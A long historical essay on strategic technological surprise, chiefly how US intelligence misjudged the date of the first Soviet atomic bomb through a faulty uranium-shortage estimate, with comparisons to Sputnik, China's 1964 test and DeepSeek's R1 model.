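# Strategic surprise from underestimated rival technology programs, from the Soviet bomb to DeepSeek

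## What does it mean to be surprised by a rival's technology?

Several times since 1945, Americans have found a rival's technology further along than they had believed. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, which Americans nicknamed Joe-1, after Stalin. On 4 October 1957 it put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. China tested its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964, at Lop Nur in the west of the country. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1, a language model that anyone could download, with performance close to that of the best American models then on the market.

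A strategic surprise is a rival's advance that comes earlier, on a larger scale or by a different route than a government or public expected, and that changes the government's security plans. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) count a surprise as strategic only if it calls for a major response. They accept the awkward consequence that policymakers partly decide which surprises are strategic. A government that overreacts to a modest surprise can turn it into a strategic one.

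### Date, route and scale

Langan Riekhof and Lin sort technological surprises by the stage a technology has reached, from scientific breakthrough to side effects decades later. Asking what the forecaster got wrong is more useful for judging a forecast about a rival's program.

Often the surprise is that a rival builds what everyone expected, but sooner. The standard case is Joe-1, the first Soviet nuclear test, in August 1949. American officials had assumed that the Soviet Union would eventually have a bomb, but the CIA's best guess was mid-1953.

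A rival can also surprise a forecaster by reaching the expected result through a route the forecaster had dismissed or never considered. American analysts expected China's first device to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. Either material makes a bomb, but this error is arguably worse than a wrong date, because the rival must have a plant, a supplier or a technique that is missing from the forecaster's picture, and every later forecast depends on that picture. In his memo *The Chinese Test*, Thomas Hughes (1964), the State Department's intelligence chief, told the Secretary of State that estimates of China's future capability could now range from very low to very high, depending on which explanation of the uranium one believed. Langan Riekhof and Lin see DeepSeek in similar terms. Chinese engineers who were short of the best chips worked on fitting their software closely to the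 hardware they had, and China watchers had not considered that they might.

A rival's program can also surprise by its scale, meaning how many bombs, missiles or models it produces and how big they are. Estimates of scale usually multiply an input by an efficiency, and either number can be wrong. According to a State Department note that accompanied the July 1949 estimate of the Soviet atomic program, the forecast for the Soviet stockpile in 1957 assumed about 2,500 tons of uranium metal. It also assumed that Soviet engineers would get twice as much plutonium out of their uranium as the Americans had been getting. Without that doubling, the maximum stockpile shrank by as much as half, so an analyst could be right about the uranium supply and still be wrong about the number of bombs by a factor of two. People can also overestimate scale, as in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many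 Americans believed in a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that did not exist.

### Knowing that, and knowing when

Intelligence officers distinguish strategic warning, which is knowing that something is coming, from tactical warning, which is knowing when. Jack Davis (2003), who had worked for the CIA since 1956, wrote that tactical warning concerns when, where and how a specific incident will happen, while strategic warning concerns changes in the level or character of a threat. Strategic warning comes well before signs of any particular incident, rests mostly on inference, and is meant to help officials decide what to prepare for. Davis admitted that the line was somewhat arbitrary, and usage has stayed loose. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, found surprisingly little consensus among US intelligence agencies on how to define warning.

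Davis compared strategic warning to the position of a homeowner who cannot know which night a burglar will come but can still buy good locks, lights and an alarm, though without ever being sure that a burglar exists. Davis was thinking mainly of attacks, but the case for strategic warning is, if anything, stronger for a rival's technology program. Two or three years' notice gives a government time to change its budgets, reassure its allies or speed up a program of its own. The exact date is much less useful, because nobody was going to intercept Sputnik, and knowing the day of a bomb test gives a government little more than extra hours to draft a statement.

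A government that has been warned can also do nothing. Davis judged from the public record that officials had received and believed strategic warning of the 11 September 2001 attacks from intelligence agencies, but had not taken measures to match. President Eisenhower had good reason to expect a Soviet satellite by the end of 1957, but had decided that coming second would not matter much.

An event can astonish the public but hardly surprise the government, because the government usually keeps its warnings secret and people outside a small circle learn of the rival's progress from the news. Officials can also share a warning, as Secretary of State Dean Rusk did on 29 September 1964, when he said publicly that China was approaching its first nuclear test, 17 days before it happened. Langan Riekhof and Lin count a surprise as strategic only if it catches decision makers off guard, though they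 allow that this can happen even to officials who have had a warning. Sputnik is a doubtful case by that standard, but they are probably right to list it, because an alarmed press and Congress can force a well-informed president to respond. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, was created the year after Sputnik. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that DeepSeek's release shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers.

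Leaders' later statements are poor evidence of what they had expected. When Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September 1949, he told Americans that the government had always taken the probability of a foreign bomb into account (statement published by the Truman Library). The government had expected a Soviet bomb, but not so soon, so his statement was misleading. On the day of the Chinese test, President Johnson said it came "as no surprise to the United States Government," in a statement filed with *Implications of A Chinese Communist Nuclear Detonation and Nuclear Capability* (1964). Rusk's announcement made Johnson's claim more credible than Truman's, but Johnson spoke before his analysts knew about the uranium.

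### Earliest and most probable dates

A government's expectations are easiest to find in its estimates, which are written intelligence judgments about what a rival can do now or will be able to do by a given date. From 1946 to 1950, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) wrote the national estimates, drawing on the intelligence branches of other departments. Later cases involve the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), which the agencies agree on jointly while recording any dissents, and the Special NIE (SNIE), which answers one urgent question.

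Estimates mix what analysts know with what they are guessing. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office for most of the 1950s and 1960s, gives the example of an officer briefing on a set of aerial photographs. The photographs show a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which is a fact. The airfield is "almost certainly" military, which is a judgment with little doubt. The country could possibly enlarge it into a base for long-range bombers, which is speculation. All three statements can end up in one paragraph, and a busy reader may give them equal weight. Drafters often tried to prevent this. In its first estimate of Soviet weapons programs, from October 1946, ORE described any ten-year forecast of Soviet production as "at best educated guesswork" (Steury 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*).

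Estimates also tend to be about capability. An estimate that a rival *could* launch a satellite in a certain year is not a prediction that it will, although the two are easy to confuse after the event.

Dates cause even more confusion, because one estimate may contain two of them. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), which Truman received in July 1948, put the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was even "remotely possible" at mid-1950 and the most probable date at mid-1953. The earliest possible date assumes that the rival makes no serious mistakes, while the most probable date allows for the usual delays. On a curve showing how likely the bomb is to be finished in each month, the earliest possible date is where the curve first rises above zero, and the most probable date is the peak.

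These two dates serve different purposes. The State Department's note of 1949 explained that military planners "place a premium on being safe" and so assume that the Soviets will solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly. Someone deciding when American cities need air defenses should plan around the earliest date. Someone judging how long the American monopoly will probably last needs the peak and, ideally, some idea of the curve's width. The chance that the rival will have a bomb by, say, the end of 1951 is the area under the curve to the left of that point, which neither date gives. That chance can be large even when the peak is still more than a year away.

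The CIA's error about the earliest possible date was more serious than its error about the most likely date, even though the first was off by fewer months. A Soviet test in 1951 would have been unwelcome but consistent with the 1948 memo. The actual test came about ten months before the earliest date the CIA had called remotely possible, so it fell entirely outside the forecast range.

Later writers have been careless about which date they measure from. The test came a little under four years before mid-1953 and less than a year before mid-1950. William Burr (2019) of the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, says it came one to four years sooner than analysts had expected, which roughly covers both dates. Langan Riekhof and Lin say it came at least five years early and cite the 1948 memo, which does not support that figure.

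The same trap appears in the *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63* (1963), on China. It gives a date for a first test, then adds that "even a normal number of difficulties" would postpone it to late 1964 or 1965. A reader who remembered only the first date would have thought the Chinese were running late by October 1964, when they were at the early end of the range for a program with normal difficulties.

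### Bombs, rockets and chips

An atomic bomb needs fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, whose atoms split in a chain reaction. Producing this material is the hardest part of building a first bomb, and there are two ways to do it.

Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238, which is no use as bomb fuel, and 0.7 percent uranium-235, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009). An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, typically to 90 percent or more for a weapon. This is difficult because the two isotopes are chemically almost identical and differ only slightly in mass. In 1964 the usual method was gaseous diffusion, in which a plant pushes a gaseous uranium compound through barriers repeatedly, and the lighter molecules get through slightly more often. Hughes put a diffusion plant's electricity needs at about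 100 megawatts, which would be hard to hide on a poor country's power grid.

The other way is to put uranium in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant then separates the plutonium chemically. This is simpler than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but the used fuel is so radioactive that workers must handle it remotely from behind heavy shielding. Grape, Branger and colleagues (2025) note in *Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons* that reactors are generally harder to conceal than enrichment plants because satellites can detect their heat. Both methods start with uranium ore, so analysts in the 1940s hoped to forecast Soviet bombs from the amount of ore the Soviets had.

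A plutonium reactor running on natural uranium also needs a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons to keep the reaction going. Graphite and heavy water both work. The choice of moderator mattered in 1949. The State Department's note cited definite proof of a large Soviet heavy-water program and added that the Soviets could not make enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951 with heavy-water reactors alone. It reported "not even low grade rumors" of reactor-grade graphite, although its author did not rule it out. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium from graphite reactors, according to Grape and colleagues. Joe-1, the textbook example of a surprise about timing, was therefore also partly a surprise about the type of reactor the Soviets used.

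Rockets are simpler. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.8 kilometers per second. The warhead of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a warhead from one continent to another, has to go nearly as fast. If the target is an angle $\varphi$ away around the globe, the lowest speed that will reach it, ignoring the air, is

$$v = v_c\sqrt{\frac{2\sin(\varphi/2)}{1+\sin(\varphi/2)}}$$

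where $v_c$, about 7.9 kilometers per second, is the speed of a circular orbit at ground level. A target 10,000 kilometers away is a quarter of the way around the Earth, so $\varphi$ is 90 degrees and the answer is about 7.2 kilometers per second. A rocket that can put a given weight into orbit can therefore throw at least the same weight at another continent.

Sputnik weighed about 180 pounds, much less than a hydrogen bomb of the period. To deliver a bomb, a missile also needs accurate guidance and a warhead that survives the heat of re-entry, and a satellite launch proves neither. However, Sputnik's launcher was itself a large Soviet ICBM. Grape and colleagues explain that early Soviet warheads were much larger than American ones, so Soviet designers had to build large missiles to lift them.

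In AI, analysts try to count compute, the processing power used to train or run a model. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts text well. By a common rule of thumb, this takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each word or word fragment in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion fragments would therefore need 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One modern AI chip, a processor that does huge numbers of multiplications in parallel, would take more than 400 years to do this, while five thousand chips would take about five weeks.

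Developers buy so many chips because models get better, fairly predictably, as their size, data and compute grow, a pattern developers call scaling laws. Huw Roberts explains this in *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* (2025), a commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI. Scaling laws are also why the United States uses export controls, legal limits on selling specified goods abroad, to keep the best chips out of China. DeepSeek trained its models on H800 chips from the American company Nvidia, which it had obtained before the October 2023 controls covered them.

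R1 was a reasoning model. Developers train such a model to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, largely by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check. The extra steps make it much better at mathematics and programming, but they take extra compute every time somebody asks a question. An outsider who knows only how many chips were used in training therefore cannot fully judge how good the model is or how much hardware its owner needs to serve it widely.

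## Why did American intelligence expect the Soviet bomb in 1953?

The CIA's forecasters began with a range of dates. On 31 October 1946, in one paragraph of a short estimate on Soviet weapons in general, ORE wrote that the Soviet Union could probably bring an atomic bomb to the production stage between 1950 and 1953, and could have a stockpile by 1956. Over the next three years, the CIA's central date moved to 1953 and stayed there.

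By 15 December 1947 ORE thought it doubtful that the Soviets could produce a bomb before 1953 and almost certain that they could not do so before 1951, but said it could not estimate a probable date. Seven months later, the CIA's memo to Truman gave mid-1950 as the earliest date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The reason for this new confidence is unclear. The CIA told Truman that it had learned nothing since December that required a change in its argument, and that it still could not determine how far the Soviet project had got. Its only news about Soviet progress was that in the summer of 1947 "the highest Soviet authority", presumably Stalin, had been seriously disturbed by the lack of it. That may have moved the analysts towards 1953, though such impatience was also a reason to expect the project to speed up.

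The joint committee that wrote the estimate of 1 July 1949 kept both dates, and the CIA sent them out again on 24 August, five days before the test. On 9 September Truman received the CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949), which listed an atomic explosion in Asia first among the possible causes of abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific. Burr (2009) recounts that on 20 September the CIA's ORE nevertheless produced a paper that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. That same day Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, and other scientists wrote to the head of the Air Force supporting the finding that the Soviets had already exploded a bomb.

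Steury concludes that the forecasts became more precise but less accurate. He is right about the central date, since the middle of the 1946 range was a little over two years late and mid-1953 was almost four years late. But the earliest date moved between 1950 and 1951 without getting steadily worse, and the CIA's analysts made their closest guess in June 1947 and then dropped it.

### The American timetable

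Most of the CIA's atomic analysts were physicists and engineers, and many had come from the foreign intelligence section of the Manhattan Project. They had hoped to follow Soviet work through published papers, with some help from secret sources. But Soviet scientists had stopped discussing atomic energy openly when the war began, and the Ministry for Internal Affairs, which ran the secret police, managed the bomb plants. By March 1948, CIA officers in the field were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out of the Soviet Union.

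The analysts tried to work out what stage the Soviets had reached, then estimated the time remaining from the pace of a project they knew. The July 1948 memo acknowledged that they had to rely on American, British and Canadian experience. Only the Americans had built a bomb, so in practice the analysts used the pace of the Manhattan Project.

ORE's analysts used this method in their June 1947 report. They believed that the Soviets had, at best, a very small pilot reactor like the one Enrico Fermi's team had started in Chicago in December 1942. The first American test came 31 months later, in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, the date the analysts gave as the "absolute lower limit" for a single Soviet bomb.

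The pace in this calculation was almost exactly right. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, had started a small reactor in Moscow on 25 December 1946, about five months before the report. Thirty-one months from that date is late July 1949, and the test came on 29 August. Steury writes that American experience did not offer a valid timeline for the Soviet program. That seems too harsh, although the close match was partly luck, since the Soviets lost time to poor ore and gained time from spying. The analysts' bigger mistake was to treat the American pace as the fastest the Soviets could go, and then assume that the real program would be years slower. Steury thinks that faith in Western controls on ore and equipment probably explains why the estimate shifted to 1953. Low opinions of Soviet science may have contributed too.

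The analysts also used the American example to discount evidence. In his note on the July 1949 estimate, the State Department's R. Gordon Arneson wrote that the Soviets seemed to have finished a chemical plant that looked like one for extracting plutonium. A country has no use for such a plant until it has irradiated uranium to process, so this was a sign that the Soviets might be close to a bomb. Arneson suggested that analysts might have misread the evidence, or that the Soviets might have built the plant "before they had anything to extract", as the Americans had during the war. The joint committee used the plant only to support mid-1950 as the earliest possible date.

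American experience would have been a better guide to Soviet reactors than the evidence, which pointed to heavy water. Kurchatov told Stalin in 1946 that graphite would be quicker, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. The Americans had also used graphite during the war, and in 1942 the chemist Glenn Seaborg had called a heavy-water reactor "the best second line of defense".

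### What the Soviets did not have to find out for themselves

The Manhattan Project's scientists started without knowing whether a bomb would work, so they developed several ways of making fissile material at once in case some failed. Kurchatov knew that a bomb would work, and he could read the Smyth report, the official American history of the project, published by the physicist Henry Smyth in 1945. Smyth left out how to design a bomb but explained which methods had produced the material for one, so other countries could see where to put their effort.

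The Soviets also had German help, and the analysts knew a good deal about it. British intelligence reported in June 1945 that Nikolaus Riehl, whose firm had made uranium metal for the Third Reich, had left Germany with six coworkers. The Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz was soon in Soviet hands too. In 1946 the physicist Adolf Krebs went for a job interview with Riehl at Elektrostal, 40 miles east of Moscow. The Soviets let Krebs go home afterwards, and he promptly crossed to the Western side of Berlin and reported that Riehl's team was processing uranium on a production scale. Western intelligence also read the Germans' letters to their families, and an Elektrostal postmark on Riehl's letter to his former secretary confirmed where he was. This evidence suggested a large project with a head start in uranium metal, though it didn't show how close the Soviets were to a bomb. The analysts decided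 that a shortage of good ore canceled out whatever the Germans, or spies, had contributed.

The most valuable help came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs. His courier, Harry Gold, told the FBI that Fuchs had handed over written information in Santa Fe in June and September 1945. The first Soviet bomb was essentially a copy of the American plutonium design.

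After the British arrested Fuchs in February 1950, CIA officials considered how much knowing about him would have changed their forecast. W. K. Benson, the chairman of the joint atomic intelligence committee, wrote in a memo now in the CIA's *The American Response to Soviet Espionage* that his committee had made "no allowance" in July 1949 for successful spying on bomb design. Knowing about Fuchs, he wrote, would have made its predicted date appreciably earlier. A draft letter to J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, in the CIA's *Procurement from FBI of Counterespionage Information Having Positive Intelligence Value* (1950), made the stronger claim that the July estimate would have been "substantially changed".

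Benson complained that his committee was being denied useful information, much of it in the FBI's files. That complaint is a weak explanation for the July 1949 estimate. The CIA's own secret operations office, which drafted the letter to Hoover, advised against citing Fuchs as proof of any FBI failure. Apparently nobody knew in any detail what Fuchs had given the Soviets until the British questioned him a few days before his arrest. A summary by the codebreakers of the Armed Forces Security Agency, AFSA (1950), dates his identification to August 1949, after the estimate had gone out.

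But the analysts could have made some allowance for spying without knowing a spy's name. In 1946, a Canadian royal commission had exposed a Soviet spy ring interested in atomic research. ORE assumed that the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the Manhattan Project, and Steury found the same view in a CIA estimate of July 1950, five months after Fuchs's arrest. That is hard to reconcile with Benson's memo.

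Burr estimates that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, they might have tested their bomb between August 1950 and August 1951, after the CIA's earliest date but still two or three years before its most probable one. Espionage can therefore explain why the test came before the date the CIA had called remotely possible, but not most of the gap between the test and the CIA's 1953 estimate.

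### Secrecy, Berlin and the other agencies

Soviet secrecy is the best excuse for how little the analysts knew, but it hardly justifies their confidence. Analysts with so little information should give a wide range of dates, as ORE did in 1946, or decline to name a probable date, as it did in December 1947.

Another explanation, though a limited one, is that ORE was focused on other problems. Steury found that none of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet atomic program. The office worried about the Berlin blockade and a possible communist election victory in Italy. It also spent much of its effort arguing that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the West, a judgment that has held up well. The explanation is limited because the nuclear specialists gave the same dates in regular reports outside the series of formal estimates. Inattention better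 explains the paper of 20 September 1949. By then the nuclear specialists worked in a separate CIA office for scientific intelligence, and ORE had evidently lost touch with them.

The third explanation, poor coordination, was the official one even before the test. In January 1949 a committee under Allen Dulles, a wartime intelligence officer who later ran the CIA, criticized the agency for failing to coordinate intelligence, including scientific intelligence. Darling (1953) defended the agency in an internal history, *The Central Intelligence Agency*, and blamed the State Department, the FBI and above all the heads of military intelligence for many of its early troubles. According to a note at the front of the history, Darling's point of view is sometimes controversial.

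The agencies coordinated well on the forecast date. The intelligence branches of the State Department, Army and Air Force, along with the Atomic Energy Commission, all agreed to the July 1948 memo, and the Navy joined them on the committee that wrote the July 1949 estimate. They did much worse at getting raw information to the people who needed it. On 21 September 1949 the CIA's nuclear analysts asked the FBI for specific information about Soviet spying but received little of value. Within the CIA, agents' reports of calcium shipments to Riehl's plant had reached the analysts but had not changed the forecast.

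British intelligence also expected the Soviet bomb too late. In July 1948 the Joint Intelligence Committee in London forecast a bomb by January 1951, mainly because it too thought the Soviets were short of uranium. Steury does not make clear whether this was the committee's earliest date or its most likely one. If it was the most likely date, the British were two and a half years closer than the CIA, but if it was the earliest, they were about six months further off. Either way, the British forecast was not much of an independent check on the American one. Arneson's note shows that by 1949 the two governments were working out the Soviet mining rate and ore stocks together, though American law stopped them from sharing calculations of how many bombs the ore would yield.

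### Hillenkoetter's "few months"

Rear Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of the CIA, testified to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in a closed hearing on 17 October 1949. According to Burr, he argued that the estimate contained only an "error of a few months" and said he did not think "we were taken by surprise".

Hillenkoetter must have been measuring from mid-1950. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had made a similar point in public five days earlier, but more carefully. In the N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Defence Against Atomic Attack*, Bradley admitted that the test had come several months ahead of the Joint Chiefs' earliest estimates.

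Senator Brian McMahon, the committee's chairman, answered Hillenkoetter by reading out the other date, mid-1953. He had the estimate because the CIA prepared one every half-year at the committee's request. Senator Eugene Millikin called the forecast a "very bad mis-estimate". Representative Chester Holifield defended Hillenkoetter, saying that nobody could order intelligence out of Russia the way one orders groceries.

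The documents do not support Hillenkoetter's claims that the estimate was off by only a "few" months and that nobody was surprised. He was counting ten months, which is long for a "few", from a date he had described to Truman as only remotely possible. Measured from the date he had called most probable, the error was 46 months. He could fairly have said that military planners were supposed to work from the earlier date, but even that date was too late, so this would not show that nobody was surprised.

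Senator Edwin Johnson asked how the Soviets could have stumbled on the best method without outside help. Hillenkoetter credited the high quality of Soviet science. By then British intelligence and the FBI had identified Fuchs, but Benson's committee did not hear about him until after his arrest.

### The end of ORE

The missed forecast contributed to ORE's abolition, but the office was already in trouble. The Dulles committee had recommended replacing it with a small division that would combine the work of the other agencies. The CIA refused, arguing that it alone was responsible for its estimates. According to the State Department's history of these years, the impasse lasted until the Korean War broke out in June 1950, which ORE had also failed to foresee. General Walter Bedell Smith replaced Hillenkoetter that October and abolished ORE in November.

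Steury writes that the Soviet bomb was foremost among the specific intelligence failures that people cited as reasons for the reorganization. It seems to have been more an argument for the change than its cause, since Smith largely carried out a plan that predated the test. He set up a Board of National Estimates, as the Dulles committee had recommended, and brought in Sherman Kent. The agencies produced the subsequent National Intelligence Estimates jointly, but working jointly would not obviously have corrected the atomic forecast, since they had already agreed on it.

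## How did belief in a uranium shortage outweigh the evidence?

The agencies' firmest point of agreement was that the Soviet Union was short of uranium. They had good reason to think so, since the American and British governments had been working since 1944 to limit its supply.

### Buying up the ore

Steury defines high-grade uranium ore as ore that is at least half uranium, and the Americans had a near-monopoly on it. Soviet engineers often had to use ore that was only 1 or 2 percent uranium, which meant processing 50 to 100 tons of ore for every ton of metal.

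General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted to keep uranium from the Soviets. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) says his staff went through tens of thousands of documents on uranium deposits in more than 50 countries. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust, which Groves chaired, to buy ore and mining rights. In 1945 the Trust persuaded Belgium to sell it the whole output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo, and Brazil and the Netherlands agreed to withhold their uranium from the Soviets. To hide the spending from Congress, the Manhattan Project passed tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account. According to Physics Today's *The secret search for uranium in Cold War Morocco*, American geologists thought usable deposits were rare enough to be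 worth trying to control them all.

Groves (1945) reported the results in a letter to Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, on 3 December 1945. The Trust's countries controlled 97 percent of the uranium output of the countries then producing it. This was less reassuring than it sounds because there were not many mines, as few people had wanted uranium before the war except for the radium in it. Groves also reported that the Trust's countries had only 35 percent of the large low-grade deposits that a country might develop in ten years or more if it ignored the cost. The rest were in Russia and Argentina. He thought the Soviets probably could not use their own ore unless they "completely disregarded" costs, which is roughly what Stalin did.

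The letter also assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. By then the Soviets had taken about 300 tons of uranium compounds from Germany.

Historians often quote Groves as saying that the Soviets would need up to 20 years to build a bomb. In 1948 he was still confident, though he now emphasized industry. He told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets didn't have enough precision industry, skill or scientists to come close to matching the Manhattan Project. Soviet engineers loaded their first plutonium production reactor that same year.

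The Americans also restricted exports of equipment. In April 1946 they put vacuum pumps on a control list, which stopped an order from Amtorg, the Soviet trading organization in New York. (These controls predate CoCom, the Western export-control committee set up in 1949, though Steury and others credit them to it.) In 1947 the American military command in Europe stopped shipments of vacuum pumps and heat-resistant steel to the Soviet zone of Germany.

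Some goods got through the embargo. In *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, Henry Lowenhaupt, one of the CIA's atomic analysts, identified about $3 million worth of goods that a Soviet team had bought in the United States, apparently for the atomic program. They included the machinery for an entire plant to extract radium from uranium ore wastes. Lowenhaupt later doubted that the controls had slowed the Soviets much. But in March 1948 the analysts assumed that the controls were working, and concluded that a shortage of laboratory equipment was keeping Soviet atomic plants close to the limit of their capacity.

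### Thirty tons of calcium

The best evidence against a serious uranium shortage came from Bitterfeld, a huge chemical works in East Germany. In December 1946 one of its former engineers told the Americans in Berlin that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of calcium metal a day for the Soviet Union. He wrongly believed that calcium slowed some process in atomic explosives. Lowenhaupt recalled in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that the analysts had been waiting for a lead like this. They knew that Riehl, who was now in the Soviet Union, had used calcium to make uranium metal during the war.

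By mid-January 1947 they had confirmed that the Soviets wanted 30 tons of calcium a month and that the plant had to distill it. American firms made only 3 to 5 tons a year for non-atomic uses, but German industry is a better comparison because American plants normally made uranium metal with magnesium, which was cheaper. During the war Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons of calcium a month for radio tubes, but it was only 95 percent pure. No German industry needed 30 tons of distilled calcium a month, but a reactor builder did, because even traces of boron in the uranium would absorb neutrons and could stop the chain reaction.

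Frank Spedding, a uranium specialist at the Ames Laboratory in Iowa, told the analysts that calcium worked best with uranium fluoride:

$$\mathrm{UF_4 + 2\,Ca \rightarrow U + 2\,CaF_2}$$

Two calcium atoms, with a combined weight of about 80 atomic units, free one uranium atom, which weighs 238. A ton of calcium can therefore yield at most 2.97 tons of uranium, and 30 tons can yield about 89. No plant achieves the maximum, and the CIA estimated up to 60 tons of uranium a month.

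In their report of 1 June 1947, the analysts wrote that the calcium seemed to be meant for two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts, about the same as two of the American reactors at Hanford. They also estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide on hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves. At 60 tons a month, the reserves would last about three years and the oxide about seven months more.

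Building such an industry with less than four years' supply of ore would be odd, so either the Soviets were planning badly or they had more uranium than the analysts thought. The analysts wrote that the reserves could not support a project of this size and that, according to their best information, it was "not proceeding well". Lowenhaupt wrote that it did not occur to them that their estimate of the uranium might be too low, which he called hubris.

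The evidence from Bitterfeld kept improving. By late 1947 Spedding had tested samples of the distilled calcium and found it pure enough for American reactors. A British agent at the plant then supplied monthly shipping figures, box by box, and by 1948 Lowenhaupt thought the British knew as much about the operation as the Soviets did. The analysts also had the plans for a calcium plant in the Soviet Union that would make another 30 tons a month. Its designers had allowed for doubling the section that supplied its raw material. Lowenhaupt later thought the analysts should have followed this clue.

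By mid-1949 the plant had distilled 680 tons of calcium, enough to make about 1,500 tons of uranium metal. The ore estimate allowed for 850 tons, or 1,320 at most. The joint committee relied on the ore estimate and assumed that the Soviets were building one large reactor, although the calcium suggested two.

The analysts missed other clues in the calcium orders. In November 1946 the Soviets had sent Bitterfeld purity requirements based on theory alone, and in February 1947 they replaced them with much more realistic ones. Lowenhaupt later realized that they could do this because their first small reactor had started up at Christmas. At the time, the analysts thought the Soviets had taken measurements on a partial model of a reactor, so they dated the real reactor about six months too late. The purity requirements also suggested that the Soviets were using graphite, since a heavy-water reactor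 can tolerate less pure uranium. But the Americans used very pure uranium in both types, and the analysts assumed that the Soviets might too.

British and American intelligence officers had no doubt that the calcium was for Soviet uranium production. In the spring of 1948 they planned to sabotage the Soviet reactors by adding boron to the calcium. They used a form rich in boron-10, the isotope that absorbs neutrons, so that a tiny amount would ruin the uranium. The Americans gave the boron to the British, but Bitterfeld stopped distilling calcium for a year. Unrefined calcium needed a larger dose, which the agent there refused to add because he was afraid of being caught. The plan ended with the Soviet bomb test in August 1949, and the boron went back into storage in the United States.

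### Why analysts trusted the ore estimate

Burr writes in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that ORE failed to consider the calcium reports. That may be true of ORE's general analysts, but the nuclear specialists calculated what the calcium implied and then rejected the result.

Steury suggests that the analysts, as scientists, were uncomfortable with information from secret agents and preferred hard data. This is only partly convincing, because by 1948 they had shipping records and laboratory tests for the calcium, as well as wartime aerial photographs showing that the plant was big enough to make it. Those are harder data than an estimate of how much ore lies underground in a closed country.

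The ore estimate rested on prewar geological surveys, which mostly reflected how little the Soviets had searched for uranium. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) describes how Soviet scientists spent the 1930s trying to interest their government in radioactive minerals. They had little money and, at the end of 1940, only 1.5 tons of uranium. Since nobody had much use for uranium, the state had no reason to pay for a thorough search.

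Known reserves were a poor guide even where geologists could work freely. The US Geological Survey once estimated that known American reserves in ore above 0.1 percent held only 2,800 tons of uranium, excluding several deposits. This was only slightly more than the 2,200 tons analysts attributed to the Soviet Union in 1947. The two countries later became the world's largest uranium producers.

Analysts may also have trusted the ore estimate because their governments were acting on it. When a government tries to deny a rival an input such as uranium ore or AI chips, its analysts watch that input closely and can easily assume the rival is short of it.

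Yet the CIA's own figures did not justify expecting the first bomb as late as 1953. The 514 tons of oxide contained about 436 tons of uranium. In 1948 and 1949, the analysts estimated that a reactor could reasonably produce 200 to 400 grams of plutonium from each ton of uranium. Even at the lower rate, that stock would yield about 87 kilograms of plutonium, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6. A shortage of ore was therefore a weak reason to expect the first bomb late, though it could limit how many the Soviets built.

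In July 1948 the CIA told Truman that its earlier estimates of Soviet uranium reserves had been too low. It raised its forecast of the number of bombs the Soviets could have by 1955 to a maximum of 20 if they built the first in 1953, or 50 if they built it in 1950. It did not move up its estimated date for the first bomb. Leaving the date unchanged made sense if the ore supply did not determine it, but in that case the shortage should not have made the analysts so sure that the bomb would come late. On 24 August 1949 the CIA reported that the Soviets were developing "various means" of using low-grade ore, and that it could not estimate on what scale.

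On 29 September 1949, six days after Truman announced the Soviet test, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, Willard Machle, sent Hillenkoetter a memo. In it, as quoted by Steury, Machle complained of "the almost total failure of conventional intelligence" in estimating Soviet progress on the bomb. He meant the estimates of uranium supplies inside the Soviet Union, which he said were "predicated entirely on geologic reasoning". Steury takes this to mean that the CIA failed more at analysis than at collecting information, and the Bitterfeld evidence supports that.

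But Machle was only partly right, because by then the analysts thought most Soviet ore came from outside the Soviet Union. The State Department's note of July 1949 put Soviet production at 570 to 850 tons of oxide a year, about four-fifths of it from foreign ore. It gave 250 to 400 tons for Saxony, in East Germany, and 200 to 250 for Czechoslovakia. It also forecast that the Soviets would exhaust the Saxon deposits in about a year. In *State within the GDR state*, Wismut, the company that mined those deposits, puts its total production over 45 years at 216,350 tons of uranium.

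### Where the uranium came from

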